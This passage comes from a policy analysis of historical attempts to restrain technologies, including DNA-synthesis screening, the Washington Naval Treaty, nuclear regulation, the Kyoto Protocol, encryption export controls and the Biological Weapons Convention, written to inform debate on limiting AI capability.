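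Screening 80% of gene-synthesis orders could block much less than 80% of dangerous purchases, because a person with bad intentions needs only one willing seller and may know which companies don't screen. Buyers who don't know risk having a company refuse the order and report it. By contrast, if companies making 80% of the world's CFCs had stopped, and the rest had not expanded, about 80% of the damage would have stopped too.

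Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want to preserve that uncertainty. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, and one of their goals for 2030 is to keep buyers from easily finding out which companies are lax. They also want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, which is stricter than a goal of 80% of sales because it counts small companies equally.

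The new American policy should increase screening coverage. Federal grantees and contractors make up a very large share of American buyers of double-stranded DNA, according to the Venter Institute's 2015 report, which Epstein and colleagues quote. A supplier that has to screen those customers' orders may find it simpler to screen every order. But drug companies are also major buyers of DNA, and a supplier with only private customers has no new obligation. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They argue that a requirement covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

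Benchtop synthesizers pose a different problem because they let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a company. Under the new policy, the machines that federally funded laboratories buy must not run any job that verified screening software hasn't approved. Machines already in use are exempt, according to Wang (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a report on the policy for Chinese scientists. Exhaust limits left a similar gap for older cars. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old synthesizers or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it.

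IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone working full-time on the security of benchtop machines.

### Has screening slowed DNA synthesis?

No published study shows that screening slowed the technology, and the price record makes a large effect unlikely. Prices fell fastest between 2003 and 2015, while companies were adopting screening. Gene prices fell more slowly after that, but the US government had not yet made screening compulsory. Twist Bioscience, the cheapest of the four companies in the BioBricks comparison, has supported bills to require screening, which suggests that companies can screen orders and still keep prices low.

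A small effect is harder to rule out. Screening adds a cost to every order, and under Wright's law any lost sales would also slow later price cuts. Researchers could look for such an effect with difference-in-differences, comparing the prices of genes, which the 2010 guidance covered, with those of oligos, which it did not. They might not learn much, though, because the guidance was voluntary and some companies had already been screening genes for years.

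The governments and organizations behind screening have also made clear that they don't want to slow the technology. ASPR, part of the US health department, describes the aim on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* as keeping dangerous sequences from "individuals without a legitimate need for them." S. 3741 directs regulators to avoid unnecessary burdens on industry and warns that the United States could lose its lead in biotechnology. Monrad and colleagues list cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals. Even the biologist George Church's 2004 proposal to license synthesis machines and the chemicals they use was about who could use the technology.

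Gene synthesis doesn't prove that policy can't bend an exponential trend, because nobody has seriously tried to bend this one.

### Has screening prevented misuse?

There is no public record of an attack using mail-order DNA, either before or after companies began screening orders, so the absence of attacks since then is weak evidence that screening works. Counting refused orders wouldn't help much, because some may have come from honest scientists with incomplete paperwork.

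Epstein and colleagues describe three views of the risk. One group of experts thinks screening is largely for show, because research institutions already oversee dangerous work. Critics have also argued that making a virus takes practical skill, which can't be ordered online. A second group values screening mainly because it protects the industry from liability. A third fears that AI could help many more people engineer a pandemic, and wants every order screened.

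The third view has become more plausible as AI has improved. According to the open letter of June 2026, AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties. The letter also describes the evidence about the present threat as "genuinely mixed." If practical skill has been the main obstacle until now, screening may have prevented very little so far but could still become important later.

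ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which argues for mandatory screening, cites a British estimate that each £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how many attacks would happen without screening. Still, screening is cheap and a pandemic could kill millions, so screening could be worth the money even if it had only a tiny chance of preventing one.

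The alternative is to measure how well companies detect dangerous orders in tests. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to pass realistic tests by 2030. Past tests reviewed by Epstein and colleagues found gaps in screening, and developers have fixed some of those gaps. Companies shouldn't be able to tell a test from a real order, because Volkswagen's software showed that a product can pass an official test and fail in ordinary use. S. 3741 would require tests at random intervals. NIST is also supposed to test suppliers under the new policy, but only if it has the money.

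## Has policy ever held back the best version of a technology?

Gene-synthesis screening restricts who can buy DNA, exhaust limits made cars cleaner, and the Montreal Protocol ended most CFC production. None of these policies aimed to hold back the best version of a technology, which a limit on AI capability would have to do.

The clearest case of a policy holding back the best version of a technology is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which stopped battleships from getting bigger for about fifteen years. Other cases are more doubtful. Safety rules helped make American nuclear plants more expensive, but nobody wanted that result. A 1974 pause in genetic engineering lasted only months. Airliners would probably have stayed below the speed of sound even if the United States had never banned supersonic flight over land.

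### The race to build bigger battleships

HMS Dreadnought, which Britain completed in 1906, had a displacement, or weight, of about 18,000 tons. HMS Hood, completed in 1920, displaced 41,200 tons. The largest warship had therefore grown about 6% a year, doubling in about twelve years. A bigger ship could carry heavier guns, thicker armor and more powerful engines, so size is a reasonable measure of the frontier.

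The next ships were going to be even bigger. In October 1921 Britain ordered four of about 48,000 tons each. Japan was working toward a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships and usually had thinner armor. The United States was talking about a fleet clearly larger than Britain's, and the First World War had left Britain nearly bankrupt, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog.

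That November the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop work on their unfinished battleships, scrap many old ones and build no more for ten years. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty along these lines in February 1922. The table gives the treaty's main limits, taken from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States.

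| Type of ship | Largest ship (tons) | Largest gun (inches) | US and British totals (tons each) | Japanese total (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 | 16 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 | 8 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Other warships | 10,000 | 8 | No limit | No limit |

Britain could keep Hood, and each country could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The signatories had to make most of the ships they gave up unfit for war within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen.

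### What the treaty held back

Hood was still the largest warship in the world when the Second World War began in 1939. The following ships show how designs changed before, during and after the treaty. Later figures exclude the weight of fuel, as the treaty's definition did, so they are slightly low compared with the earlier ones.

| Completed | Ship | Country | Displacement (tons) | Main guns (inches) | Top speed (knots) |
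|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Dreadnought | Britain | 18,000 | 12 | 21 |
| 1920 | Hood | Britain | 41,200 | 15 | 31 |
| 1921 | Maryland | United States | 32,600 | 16 | 21 |
| 1927 | Nelson | Britain | 34,000 | 16 | 23 |
| 1941 | North Carolina | United States | 37,000 | 16 | 28 |
| 1941 | Yamato | Japan | 64,000 | 18 | 27 |
| 1943 | Iowa | United States | 48,000 | 16 | 33 |
| 1946 | Vanguard | Britain | 44,500 | 15 | 30 |

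If Britain had completed its 48,000-ton ships, they would have entered service around 1925. No navy had a battleship that large until 1941, so the treaty may have delayed ships of this size by about fifteen years. However, Britain might not have found the money to finish them, and Congress might not have paid for a long arms race. According to Naval Gazing, much of what Britain scrapped was due to be scrapped anyway. But the United States and Japan gave up ships they had already started building, and they are very unlikely to have done so at the same time without an agreement.

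The treaty limited size and guns but not the quality of engines, armor or aiming equipment, and all of these improved. North Carolina was only slightly heavier than Maryland but seven knots faster. Navies also put more effort into the types of ship that the treaty restricted less. Its 10,000-ton, 8-inch limit on smaller warships came from an existing British class, and navies soon treated it as the target for a generation of "treaty cruisers". The United States and Japan finished some of their forbidden battlecruisers and battleships as aircraft carriers. The treaty didn't limit naval aircraft, and it didn't limit submarines because France and others refused.

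### Why navies accepted the limits

Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits on Japan's fleet were worth accepting because they would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The treaty allowed Japan 60% as much battleship tonnage as the United States, though Japan's economy was only 18% as large. Japan also obtained a ban on new American and British bases in much of the western Pacific. Like the limits on nuclear tests, the agreement held partly because each government thought it would do worse in an unrestricted race.

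Battleships were also hard to hide. Japan repeatedly lied about its ships' weight, but Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could conceal an excess of only about 30% before the ship's size revealed it. Governments also stretched the rules openly. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga weighed about 36,000 tons, and the US Navy justified the 3,000 tons over the limit with a clause that allowed existing ships better protection against bombs and torpedoes.

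A 1930 treaty extended the building holiday by five years and tightened the limits on cruisers. Japan then demanded equality with the United States and Britain, was refused, and gave notice that it would leave. The Washington limits expired at the end of 1936. A successor agreement kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, but Japan refused to join, and the remaining members soon raised both limits.

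### Why American nuclear plants got more expensive

People sometimes cite nuclear power as proof that regulation can reverse an exponential trend. AI Impacts describes American reactors as getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend.

The early decline in reactor construction costs is doubtful. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell among American demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, and again among the "turnkey" reactors that utilities ordered at fixed prices from 1964 to 1967. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler) objects that the demonstration reactors were far smaller than later plants and used different technology. Manufacturers also lost money on turnkey reactors, so utilities paid less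 than it cost to build them.

The later rise in costs is undisputed. American nuclear plants from the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while later ones often took 150 to 200, and the most expensive cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs multiplied by about 2.15 each time total capacity doubled, whereas solar panels get cheaper with each doubling. Costs rose within all four main standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

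Regulation certainly contributed to the rise in costs. A US government cost database, last updated in 1988, lists as causes the many new safety rules, design changes during construction to meet them, and managers preoccupied with inspections. Costs rose most steeply for plants that were under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and regulators tightened the rules.

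It is harder to say how much regulation raised the cost of nuclear plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the rise from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They also studied the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and interference from on-site safety inspection and compliance accounted for about 30% of the increase. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign, some of it for safety. The rest came mostly from less efficient construction. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or another crew was in the way.

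The 30% figure probably underestimates regulation's total effect, since safety rules also influenced the redesign and may have caused some of the delays. It also comes from a component whose direct costs were only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost. But regulation can't be the whole explanation. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that the St. Lucie 2 plant in Florida took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt. Some plants under construction in the same period, under the same federal regulator, cost three times as much. Utilities had also made 40% of American plant cancellations before the Three Mile Island accident, according to Koomey and colleagues.

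Other countries also had safety regulators, but their reactor costs generally rose less. Lovering and colleagues collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the United States was an outlier. Costs fell in South Korea, though Koomey and colleagues point out that those figures were unaudited and came from the national utility. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) even suggests that stronger regulation, together with domestic supply chains, could help to control costs. Builders can repeat what they have learned when a strict rule stays the same, but in the United States the rules kept changing while plants were under construction.

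American regulators wanted safer reactors, not fewer of them, and the government was spending heavily on nuclear research. New designs kept appearing, including the AP1000, which American utilities began building in the 2010s and which can cool itself in an emergency with much less help from operators. So regulation helped raise the cost of nuclear power and hold back its deployment, but it did less to hold back the best reactor engineers could design.

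### The 1974 pause in genetic engineering

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists around the world to put off some experiments with it, such as inserting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. The academy could not enforce the request, but AI Impacts reports that scientists complied.

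The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to keep a few kinds of experiments off limits and to let the rest go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health required the researchers it funded to follow detailed rules of this kind. It began relaxing the rules two years later, as experiments went on without accidents. Research is still more tightly regulated than it was before 1974.

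The pause lasted about seven months and covered only part of the field, so it could have delayed the frontier only slightly. The rules that replaced it probably mattered more for a few projects. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria first, using genes it had built chemically, which the strictest rules did not cover.

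Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause when the risks are uncertain. But the scientists there were a small community, few of them had much money at stake yet, and they expected to resume soon.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency objected to the booms rather than the speed itself, but it had no reliable way to monitor or control them, and researchers could not say how strong a boom people would tolerate.

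Passengers fly more slowly today than they could in the 1970s, because the Anglo-French Concorde retired in 2003. Supersonic airliners were already in trouble before the ban. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's in 1971. TWA and Pan Am turned Concorde down because they thought it would never make money, according to Mental Floss' *Why the Concorde (And Supersonic Flight) Never Took Off*. Only Air France and British Airways bought it, seven aircraft each. The Soviet Union had vast distances to cover and no such ban, yet its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, carried passengers for only about seven months. In the 1990s Boeing studied the idea again and set goals for noise and cost that a supersonic airliner could not meet, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

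The ban may have mattered more for small business jets, whose passengers will pay a lot to save time. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, points out in *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* that business jets fly 75% of their miles over land. It also argues that a government worried about noise would have limited noise, not speed. Boom has an obvious interest in the question, but the criticism is reasonable. A noise limit could have worked as a technology-forcing rule, as exhaust limits did, by rewarding whoever built a quiet enough aircraft. Under the speed limit, even a quiet aircraft could not fly at supersonic speeds over land.

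The ban never applied to military aircraft, but they have not kept getting faster either. An American SR-71 spy plane set a speed record for crewed jets in 1976 that still stands. Speed had become less valuable compared with its cost, so the ban probably held back one branch of the technology but had little effect on the frontier as a whole.

The ban may soon end. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it, and a year later the agency proposed allowing supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at ground level stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was well over ten times as strong. The ban was still in force in late August 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). Congress is considering a related bill, and the president's order requires final noise standards by June 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

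### Does progress catch up when a limit ends?

A limit on the best version of a technology delays progress less if an overhang builds up and the technology jumps ahead once the limit ends. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for past examples of this in the AI Impacts survey that includes the land speed record.

Heninger took several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time, and from 21 case studies of record-breaking performance. An overhang should appear as a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend line. Whenever a graph showed this pattern, Heninger checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause. Particle accelerators, for example, advanced in bursts, but only because each design reached its limits before physicists invented a better one.

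Even for the land speed record, a world war caused the pause, not a policy. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958, and few people had much reason to spend money on very fast cars. If more had been at stake, somebody would probably have put a jet engine in a car earlier.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry became much more efficient in those years, so alcohol could have become suddenly cheaper when the ban ended. But Americans drank less after the ban than before it. This is weak evidence against a sudden price drop, because drinking habits may have changed and Heninger found no good data on production costs.

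Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are so rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. The groups that won it are still there when it comes up for renewal, and the industry that opposed it has become poorer. When a ban does end, milder rules often replace it, as they did after the 1974 pause. But a study Heninger cites found that only about 40% of policies that voters narrowly approved in state referendums were still in force after a few decades. That share is high for such close votes, but most of the policies still ended.

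Money and people also leave a banned field. If the ban ended, investors might come back quickly, but students who chose other careers would not. If companies in the field are major buyers of the technology's inputs, a ban will also slow improvement in those inputs. Racing teams bought almost no jet engines, so the engines kept improving without their business, but AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips.

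These explanations are plausible, but the survey can't confirm them. Prohibition is the only example Heninger gives of a ban that a government imposed and then completely lifted, so the graphs probably provide little evidence about what happens when a ban ends.

### Did battleships catch up after 1936?

The survey left out the Washington Naval Treaty, and critics have offered it as a counterexample. During the Second World War, the United States built ten battleships and more than a hundred aircraft carriers, most of them small. By one count, the US Navy's total displacement rose from 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

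That count is unreliable because it mixes warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and some of its figures seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. A fleet's total tonnage also measures deployment, and depends mainly on naval spending. A country fighting a world war would have built many ships with or without a treaty.

The size of individual ships is a better test of the frontier, and the evidence is mixed. Japan completed Yamato five years after the limits expired, and it was 83% larger than they had allowed. Growth at the pre-treaty rate would have added only about 34% in five years, so this does look like catching up. But if the growth of 1906 to 1920 had continued, the largest battleship of 1941 would have displaced about 140,000 tons, more than twice as much as Yamato. That rate probably could not have lasted anyway, because ships that large would not have fitted most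 docks or the Panama Canal.

Other navies caught up less. America's largest battleships were about the size of the ones Britain had ordered in 1921, and Britain's last battleship, Vanguard, was only 8% larger than Hood had been 26 years earlier. The main American carriers of the war displaced about 27,000 tons, less than Lexington and Saratoga. The newer carriers were more powerful mostly because they carried much better aircraft, which the treaty had never restricted.

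Strategy may also explain Yamato better than an overhang does. Japan expected the United States to build more ships, so it wanted each of its own to be stronger. It had planned battleships with 18-inch guns before the treaty stopped them.

Britain's experience fits Heninger's point about money and people leaving. Naval Gazing reports that the long building holiday did "terrible damage" to the private companies that built British battleships. Admiral David Beatty, a British delegate in Washington, had foreseen this and wanted navies to keep building slowly instead of stopping.

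## Which attempts failed, and why?

The Washington Naval Treaty kept battleships from growing for about fifteen years. Three later attempts had much less success. World carbon dioxide emissions grew faster after the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 than before it. In 2000 the United States gave up most of its restrictions on exporting strong encryption, largely because foreigners could already get it elsewhere. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 while secretly expanding its own program.

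Kyoto set no limits for the countries where emissions were growing fastest. Encryption software was easy to copy, and people abroad could write their own. The biological weapons ban gave countries no reliable way to check on each other. But Kyoto probably cut some countries' emissions, and most countries that had biological weapons programs gave them up.

### The Kyoto Protocol's targets

The Kyoto Protocol required 37 industrialized countries and the European Community to bring their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012, according to the UN climate secretariat's overview, *The Kyoto Protocol*. A country's emissions depend on how much energy it uses and how much carbon dioxide each unit produces, so the targets covered deployment and harm per unit together.

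Developing countries could join the Kyoto Protocol without emissions limits, because rich countries had produced most of the extra greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Biniaz recounts in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* that, before the negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that set binding limits for developed countries without commitments for developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect only in February 2005, after Russia ratified it.

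China's emissions rose from 3.57 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 1997 to 5.88 billion in 2005 and 11.47 billion in 2021, according to The National's *A quarter of a century on, what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve* (2022). Emissions grew about 5% a year from 1997 to 2021, a rate that doubles them every 14 years. The table shows world emissions from fossil fuels and cement, calculated from the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026).

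| Period | Start (billion tons of CO₂ a year) | End (billion tons of CO₂ a year) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997, before Kyoto | 22.7 | 24.4 | 1.0% |
| 1997–2012, to the end of the first targets | 24.4 | 35.0 | 2.4% |
| 2012–2024 | 35.0 | 38.6 | 0.8% |

China accounted for over 60% of the increase between 1997 and 2021. The table doesn't isolate Kyoto's effect. Growth was unusually slow in the early 1990s because industry collapsed in the former communist countries, and it slowed again after 2012, when Kyoto covered fewer large emitters. For 2026, Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects a fall of 0.4%, which it attributes to solar and wind power and to the effects of the Iran conflict on oil.

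### Full compliance and weak penalties

Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol with a target for 2008–2012 met it, according to the final data examined in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Only nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than their limits, and they made up the difference by buying credits, mostly for emissions that other countries had avoided.

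As a group, the members emitted 2.4 billion tons a year less than their limits allowed. But Shishlov and colleagues estimate that 2.2 billion tons of this was "hot air". Emissions in Russia, Ukraine and much of Eastern Europe had fallen far below their 1990 levels before anyone signed the protocol. Negotiators still gave these countries limits close to their 1990 emissions, so they could comply without doing anything. Here too, as Barrett argues about treaties, perfect compliance may just mean that countries promised very little.

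The penalty for missing a target was also weak. According to UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, and could not sell credits in the meantime. If a country with a limit of 100 units per period emits 110, its next limit falls by 13, to 87. If it emits 110 again, it is 23 over, and the limit after that falls by about 30. The required cuts keep growing, but nobody can force the country to make them.

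The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes Barrett's 2003 objection that a country could postpone its cuts forever, bargain for a looser limit in the next period, or leave the Kyoto Protocol. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The amendment that set limits for 2013 to 2020 took legal effect on December 31, 2020, the last day of that period.

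### Whether Kyoto cut anyone's emissions

Kyoto is easier to evaluate than the Montreal Protocol because countries without limits can serve as a comparison group. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) compares emissions in 40 countries between 1997–2000 and 2004–07. Emissions per person grew 20% in countries without limits and 4% in countries with them.

Some of that gap could exist because countries that already expected slow growth were more willing to accept limits. To adjust for this, Aichele and Felbermayr used International Criminal Court membership and past population growth, which predict whether a country accepted a Kyoto limit but shouldn't affect its emissions directly. After including other controls, they estimated that Kyoto cut members' emissions by about 7% compared with what they would have been without it.

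They also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. Members' footprints did not fall, and their net imports of carbon rose by about 17 percentage points relative to their domestic emissions. If a member closes a steel mill and imports the steel instead, its own emissions fall but the world's may not. This is called carbon leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that it had canceled out the cuts in members' domestic emissions. Their second paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), found that members' imports from countries without limits contained about 8% more carbon because of the treaty.

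This may overstate the leakage. China joined the World Trade Organization around the time most members ratified Kyoto, and its exports would have surged anyway. When Aichele and Felbermayr dropped China from the sample, the effect on net carbon imports hardly changed, but the data still included other countries' imports from China. Dropping China also lowered the estimated cut in domestic emissions to 5.4%.

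Leakage can also make the 7% figure too high. Suppose a member and a non-member each emit 100 units, and a factory that emits 5 moves from the member to the non-member. The member now emits 95 and the non-member 105. The difference-in-differences estimate would be a 10-unit reduction, although the member's emissions fell by only 5 and total emissions didn't change.

Other researchers have reached conflicting results. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a version of the synthetic control method on the industrialized countries as a group and also found an emissions cut of about 7%. Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, built synthetic controls for individual countries and found very little evidence that the major emitters had cut emissions. The highest recent estimate is about 9%, from Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International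 environment agreements and emissions reduction*. But they count every country that ratified the protocol, including China and others that had no limits, so their result is weak evidence of what the limits did.

The European Union's carbon market is a clearer partial success. Since 2005, power plants and factories in the EU have needed a tradable permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimated that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tons, or 3.8%, between 2008 and 2016, even though permits were cheap. That is almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under the Kyoto Protocol.

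These gains were small on a world scale. Kyoto covered about a third of world greenhouse gas emissions, according to the IPCC report. A 7% cut in that third is about 2.3% of the total, or roughly one year's growth at the 1997–2012 rate. Even without leakage, Kyoto would have delayed the rise in world emissions by only about a year.

### Why Kyoto did so little

The most obvious explanation for the Kyoto Protocol's failure is that it left out too many countries. Adding them would have been difficult because the United States would not accept limits unless China and India did, while China and India wanted rich countries to cut first. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and that tightening Kyoto's limits would not have helped without such enforcement. The Montreal Protocol used trade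 restrictions to draw countries in, but Kyoto had nothing similar.

Trade restrictions might not have saved it either. Governments could restrict trade in CFCs and products that used them without disrupting the rest of the economy, but nearly all traded goods take energy to make. Barrett doubts that countries would see strong restrictions as credible or legitimate.

Cutting carbon dioxide was also expensive. In the ten-country game from the section on CFCs, if the cost of a cut doubled from 3 to 6, a country would join only if it would lose more than 5 in trade by staying out, instead of more than 2. In 1997 solar power cost many times more than it does now, and countries had no cheap replacement for most uses of coal and oil. The expense of cutting emissions probably mattered at least as much as the weak penalties.

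### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the most advanced methods were secret and the National Security Agency dominated the field in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). University researchers then began to publish their own methods, and by the 1990s companies needed encryption for online shopping and banking.

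American law treated most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a license to export strong ones. The government said it wanted to keep strong encryption from foreign militaries, terrorists and criminals. It also wanted to preserve its ability to read foreign communications. The policy targeted foreign access, since Americans could use encryption of any strength at home.

Regulators measured encryption strength mainly by key length. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The American edition of the Netscape web browser used 128-bit keys, and the international edition 40-bit keys. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many attempts as trying every 40-bit key. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a message with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using the university's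 idle computers.

A fixed limit on key length also allows less security every year, because computing power grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years, codebreakers can break keys one bit longer every two years. A product that was just strong enough to be useful when the government approved it would soon be too weak.

### How encryption got out

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case. The export controls did not apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions on publishing source code violated freedom of speech,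 though it later agreed to rehear the case.

Foreign programmers could also write their own software, since the mathematics was public. An industry-sponsored survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Computerwoche's *Porn out, encryption in* cites the Finnish product BestCrypt as an example of foreign software that made many of the restrictions meaningless.

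Some American companies went abroad to get around the export controls on encryption. Computerwoche reports that Sun Microsystems arranged to sell a 128-bit product developed by a Moscow firm, and RSA, a leading encryption company, bought a Japanese firm whose products the controls did not cover. Other companies had to maintain two versions of their software or lose foreign customers. Nobody knows the total cost, because it depends on how many foreigners would have bought American products without the controls.

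The government retreated in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In 1996 it moved civilian encryption products from the munitions rules to Commerce Department control and eased the limits on products with "key recovery", which let the authorities obtain a user's key. In 1998 it relaxed the controls on 56-bit encryption and backed away from key recovery. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. By then, according to the Service's *Encryption Technology*, industry and privacy groups had been lobbying Congress for years, and several committees had worked on a bill to loosen the controls.

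The controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined foreigners, but they probably delayed its everyday use. Most people used the encryption that came with their browser, which was often the weak version. Many Americans used it too, because the strong version was harder to get. The wide use of weak encryption may have helped American intelligence agencies for several years, though they have not published the evidence needed to judge. It also made the internet less secure. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old weak keys, and that attackers could force connections to use them.

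A determined person could get around the encryption controls, as with gene-synthesis screening, by finding just one source. But a DNA company has to make and ship each order, whereas a single copy of PGP could be duplicated for everyone. It is probably easier to control physical goods that few factories can make, such as the most advanced AI chips.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, so it targeted both deployment and the frontier. It did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

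The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention just as it was starting "a massive expansion" of its own program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The program had begun in the 1920s and lasted at least into the 1990s. It employed 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian organization.

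Western governments had some early warning in 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not investigate properly until the 1990s.

The program's real scale became clear only after insiders defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989 and revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, the Federation of American Scientists reports. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and provided more details. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed. The convention took effect in 1975, so the violation had gone on for 14 years when Pasechnik defected. By comparison, scientists took about six years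 to detect and report the illegal CFC-11 production.

### Would inspections have prevented it?

Inspections might have reduced one of the Soviet Union's reasons for cheating. The United States ended its own program in 1969, but American intelligence operatives spread false stories that it was continuing in secret. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue Soviet officials believed these stories and increased production of an anthrax weapon in response. The United States had no agreed way to prove that it had stopped, and given those stories, some of its officials did not want to prove it. Still, this mistaken belief can hardly explain such a large Soviet program by itself.

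The Soviet government was also unlikely to accept inspectors in 1972, so insisting on them might have prevented a treaty. Even good inspections can miss biological weapons work, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. UN inspectors had unusually broad powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. Negotiators later spent six years on an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose commercial and military secrets.

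The lack of verification better explains how the Soviet Union could hide its program for so long than why the program existed. Soviet leaders wanted the weapons and expected to get away with it.

### The countries that gave up biological weapons

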